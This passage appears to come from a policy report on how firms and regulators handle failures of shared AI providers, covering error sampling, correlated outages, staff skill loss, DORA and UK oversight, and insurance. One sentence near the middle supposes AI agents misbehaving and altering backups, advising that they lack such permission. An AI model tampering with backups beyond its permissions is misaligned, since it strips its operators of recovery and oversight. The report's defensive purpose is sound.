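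Checking a small random sample by hand also works well when an error is common. In Scenario B, 500 of the billing company's 10,000 daily invoices are wrong. Suppose a clerk checks 20 a day and recognises half the faulty ones among them. The chance of finding the error is about 40 per cent on any given day and 92 per cent within five days. On average the clerk finds it after two and a half days instead of 15. Each day of delay adds 250 hours of corrections, so finding it earlier saves about 3,000 hours. At six minutes an invoice, the checks take about 500 hours a year, so they save more time than they take if such an error happens more than once every six years.

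If the error affected only one invoice in 1,000, the same clerk would need about 100 working days to find it, so for rarer errors the firm needs a program that checks every invoice. The firm can test its clerks by adding known errors to the sample and counting how many they find. These tests also give clerks a reason to keep reading carefully when real errors are rare.

### A second provider

Let p be the share of the time that each of two providers is down, and r the correlation between their failures. Both are down for a share

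p² + r × p(1 − p)

of the time. The first term is what chance alone would give, and the second is the covariance that a shared weakness adds. With p at 1 per cent, the result is 0.01 per cent if the providers fail independently and about 0.31 per cent if r is 0.3. The table also shows what happens if the switch to the second provider fails one time in five.

| Arrangement | Time without service | Hours a year |
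|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 88 |
| Two, independent, perfect switch | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two, independent, switch fails one time in five | 0.21% | 18 |
| Two, correlation 0.3, perfect switch | 0.31% | 27 |
| Two, correlation 0.3, switch fails one time in five | 0.45% | 39 |

A second provider whose outages have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's is still worth having, since it removes more than two thirds of the lost hours. But a firm that assumed the outages were independent would expect less than an hour without service and get 27. An unreliable switch between the two does almost as much harm as the correlation, and the firm can do more about the switch.

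Nobody publishes r for a pair of AI providers, but a firm can count the hours in the past year when both had trouble and ask each one which clouds and data centres it uses. The European Central Bank (ECB) recommends mapping dependencies in this way and having fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

A firm can best confirm that its second provider works by using it every day. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). A firm that splits its work between two providers' AI models would have to write and test instructions for each model, and do so again after each update. It would also need to know that either provider could take the whole load on a day when many other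 firms were switching too. Sending all the work to one provider for an hour each month, without warning the staff, would test the switch, but not whether the provider could cope with many firms switching at once.

### Staff who can still do the work

A payroll firm that keeps clerks for emergencies also has to keep them in practice. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier studies of skills that people had stopped using. The loss grew from almost nothing after a day to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which would put an average person below about nine tenths of those who had just finished training. People lost mental skills and skills that depend on accuracy, both of which payroll requires, faster than physical ones.

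Some evidence points to the same loss among people who work with AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who began using an AI system that points out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before they had the system and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed in between.

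Clerks forget how to do the work themselves, and experienced ones leave. Tax rules change while the written procedure stays the same, and passwords to the old system expire. Someone may have removed the screen for typing in hours because nobody was using it. These problems go unnoticed until the clerks have to work without the model.

An afternoon's rehearsal can show how much slower clerks have become at working by hand. If the 20 clerks in the earlier example now clear 60 timesheet problems a day each instead of 100, one night's load of 10,000 would take them more than eight working days instead of five. Clearing that load by hand in one day would take 100 clerks even at the old speed, so the firm is better off deciding in advance which problems it must solve before payday and which can wait. Practising by hand one day a month would take about 5 per cent of each clerk's time.

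A firm should begin rehearsals with one team or a tenth of its clients, because a test can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Goldstein counts a disaster-recovery test among the causes of the November 2026 failures, apparently referring to Workday. Short tests also make services with distant deadlines look safer than they are. Switching off a card-payment model for two hours shows most of what would go wrong, but a two-hour test of payroll shows little unless it falls on a payday.

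A firm can rehearse recovering from AI misbehaviour by restoring last night's backup onto a spare machine and counting the missing records. It should also confirm that its AI agents have no permission to change the backup.

### Why firms protect themselves too little

Suppose an outage would cost a payroll firm $1 million in fees and refunds and its clients $2.4 million, the ratio Barrot and Sauvagnat found for lost sales after natural disasters. The chance of an outage is 10 per cent a year, and preventing it would cost $200,000 a year for spare clerks and a second provider. The firm would avoid an average of only $100,000 a year in losses, so it doesn't buy the protection, even though the firm and its clients together would avoid $340,000 a year.

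Rivals also gain from a firm's spare capacity. If one payroll firm fails, another with idle clerks can help serve the failed firm's clients. A firm that stays open keeps buying from suppliers it shares with its rivals, which is why Ford asked the government to rescue its rivals in 2008. The firm that pays for the spare capacity can't charge its rivals for either benefit. It also can't earn much by being the only one still working, because its contracts fix the fee.

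There is a good case that markets already solve much of this problem. In the example, the clients would gain $240,000 a year from a payroll firm that did not fail, so they should be willing to pay higher fees for one. They can write refunds into their contracts, leave a supplier that fails, and buy insurance from companies that charge careful firms less. Some firms clearly benefit from their own precautions. Southwest Airlines, which used a variety of security tools, said the CrowdStrike outage did not directly affect it, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while Delta lost as much as $500 million.

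Customers recover only a small part of their losses through contracts, however. CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million. Microsoft's likely revenue loss from its November outage is only 3 to 7 per cent of Anderson's estimate of the worldwide cost.

Clients also struggle to tell which suppliers are resilient. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), only 24 per cent of financial firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 81 per cent relied on contracts and the vendor's own assurances. A restaurant choosing a payroll firm knows far less than these banks and insurers, which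 have risk departments.

A firm's reputation suffers mostly when it fails alone. If every payroll firm rents the same model and they all fail on the same Friday, clients have no working competitor to switch to. A manager who picks the most popular provider is therefore safer from blame than one who picks a little-used provider that fails half as often. Shared failures matter most for the whole economy, but firms have the least market incentive to avoid them.

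Firms may also neglect protection that would pay for itself. Goldstein argues that boards judge technology chiefs on how much AI they adopt, while nobody sees the benefit of preventing an outage. In a KPMG survey that Goldstein cites, 62 per cent of American technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced compromises in areas including security.

The market argument is strongest for companies such as airlines, which bear most of their own losses, and weakest for suppliers with thousands of small clients, including most payroll, accounting and billing services.

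### Supervising the suppliers

Financial authorities in the European Union and Britain now supervise some of the technology companies that banks depend on. Neither had designated a dedicated AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, by early December 2026.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
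| Rules apply since | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Who designates suppliers | Three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | 4 in July 2026, 5 in November 2026 |
| Dedicated AI developers | None | None |

The European authorities start with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, software companies such as SAP, data-centre operators such as Equinix, and telecoms companies such as Orange. All three cloud companies sell access to AI models, so supervising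 them may indirectly cover some of those models.

Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that some AI companies were interested in joining. Suppliers can apply for designation themselves.

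For each critical supplier, one of the three authorities acts as lead overseer. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises, and seal offices or records during an inspection. A supplier that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, according to the extract from the law on Springlex (2022). The total penalty therefore cannot exceed about half a per cent of a year's turnover.

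Under the EU's DORA, the overseer can recommend that a supplier fix problems but can't order it to. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer names the supplier publicly. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. This would be hard to do with a supplier every bank depends on, because it would cause the outage the authorities wanted to prevent. DORA requires them to consider this risk and to give banks time to change their contracts.

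The law also provides that if the overseer can't inspect sites outside the EU, it works from whatever documents it has. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over the cloud companies.

British regulators can go beyond recommendations. They can set and enforce rules for designated suppliers, gather information and conduct investigations (HM Treasury, 2024). The detailed rules are in two policy statements, PS16/24 from the Prudential Regulation Authority and PS24/16 from the FCA. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) lists both, along with the regulations that named the first suppliers. Those suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and clients informed during major incidents (FCA,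 *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

The first four firms Britain designated were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, a committee of MPs had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026, and it has done so for the cloud providers. The law doesn't limit how many firms can be designated, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, but Wraight reports that the government expects the total to stay small.

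In the Bank of England and FCA survey, outside suppliers were involved in 53 per cent of the AI systems that British financial firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. An ECB paper of November 2026 found that banks sharing AI providers can be exposed to the same risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

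It is too early to judge whether supervision prevents failures. Microsoft was on both lists when its email service failed in November 2026, but a single outage is weak evidence either way. A clearer limitation is that both regimes protect only finance. A model used by every payroll firm in the country could fail without getting a financial supervisor's attention until wages stopped arriving in bank accounts. A separate EU directive, NIS2, sets security duties for cloud companies and firms that manage other companies' computer systems, but it doesn't name AI developers as a category.

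### Incident reports and exercises

Under DORA, a bank must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The first annual report based on these notices attributed a third of the failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). British firms will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers from 2027.

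Incident reports work well for outages but badly for silent errors, because the reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices the problem. They could be more useful if each one included the AI model involved and whether work had stopped. Supervisors could then measure how often firms that share a model fail together, instead of inferring this from laboratory tests.

Article 49 of DORA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, also allows the European authorities to run crisis exercises across the financial sector. It doesn't require them to, and it is mainly concerned with cyberattacks. An exercise could show how many banks would turn to the same backup AI provider, which no firm can find out alone. The organisers could ask every bank which provider it would use if the largest one were down for three days, then add up the answers. Eight out of ten might name the same provider,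 which might not have enough capacity for them all.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can keep a firm in business until its customers return, though it doesn't restore lost output. Companies can buy cyber policies that cover failures not caused by an attack. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, because policies had large deductibles and capped payouts.

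Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. These clauses concern claims by people whom the AI has harmed, so they matter more for Scenario B, where clients might sue the billing company, than for an outage. It is unclear how many policies contain them. A firm should ask whether its cyber policy covers the failure of a model that its software supplier rents from another company, since some policies cover only the firm's direct suppliers.

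Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI models that many firms share. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 claim in a year, and regulators require it to hold enough money to cover a bad year of the kind expected once in 200 years. Claims cost an average of $1,000 per policy. If they are independent, about 100 firms claim in a normal year and 126 in the bad year. The insurer needs $2.6 million beyond its premiums to cover the 26 extra claims, and if that capital costs 8 per cent a year, it adds about $21 to each policy.

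If all 10,000 firms rent the same model and fail together, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all claim in the same year. The insurer now needs $990 million of capital, which adds about $7,900 to each policy. The premium rises almost ninefold, although each client's own risk has not changed.

An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by selling policies in many regions, but a failed AI model would stop working for clients in every region at once. Insurers usually respond by capping the total payment for any one event, which leaves the smallest share of losses covered in failures that could affect a whole country. Governments could promise to share the largest losses, as the American government did for terrorism after 2001. Premiums would fall, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk of many systems failing together, which regulators can't yet measure.
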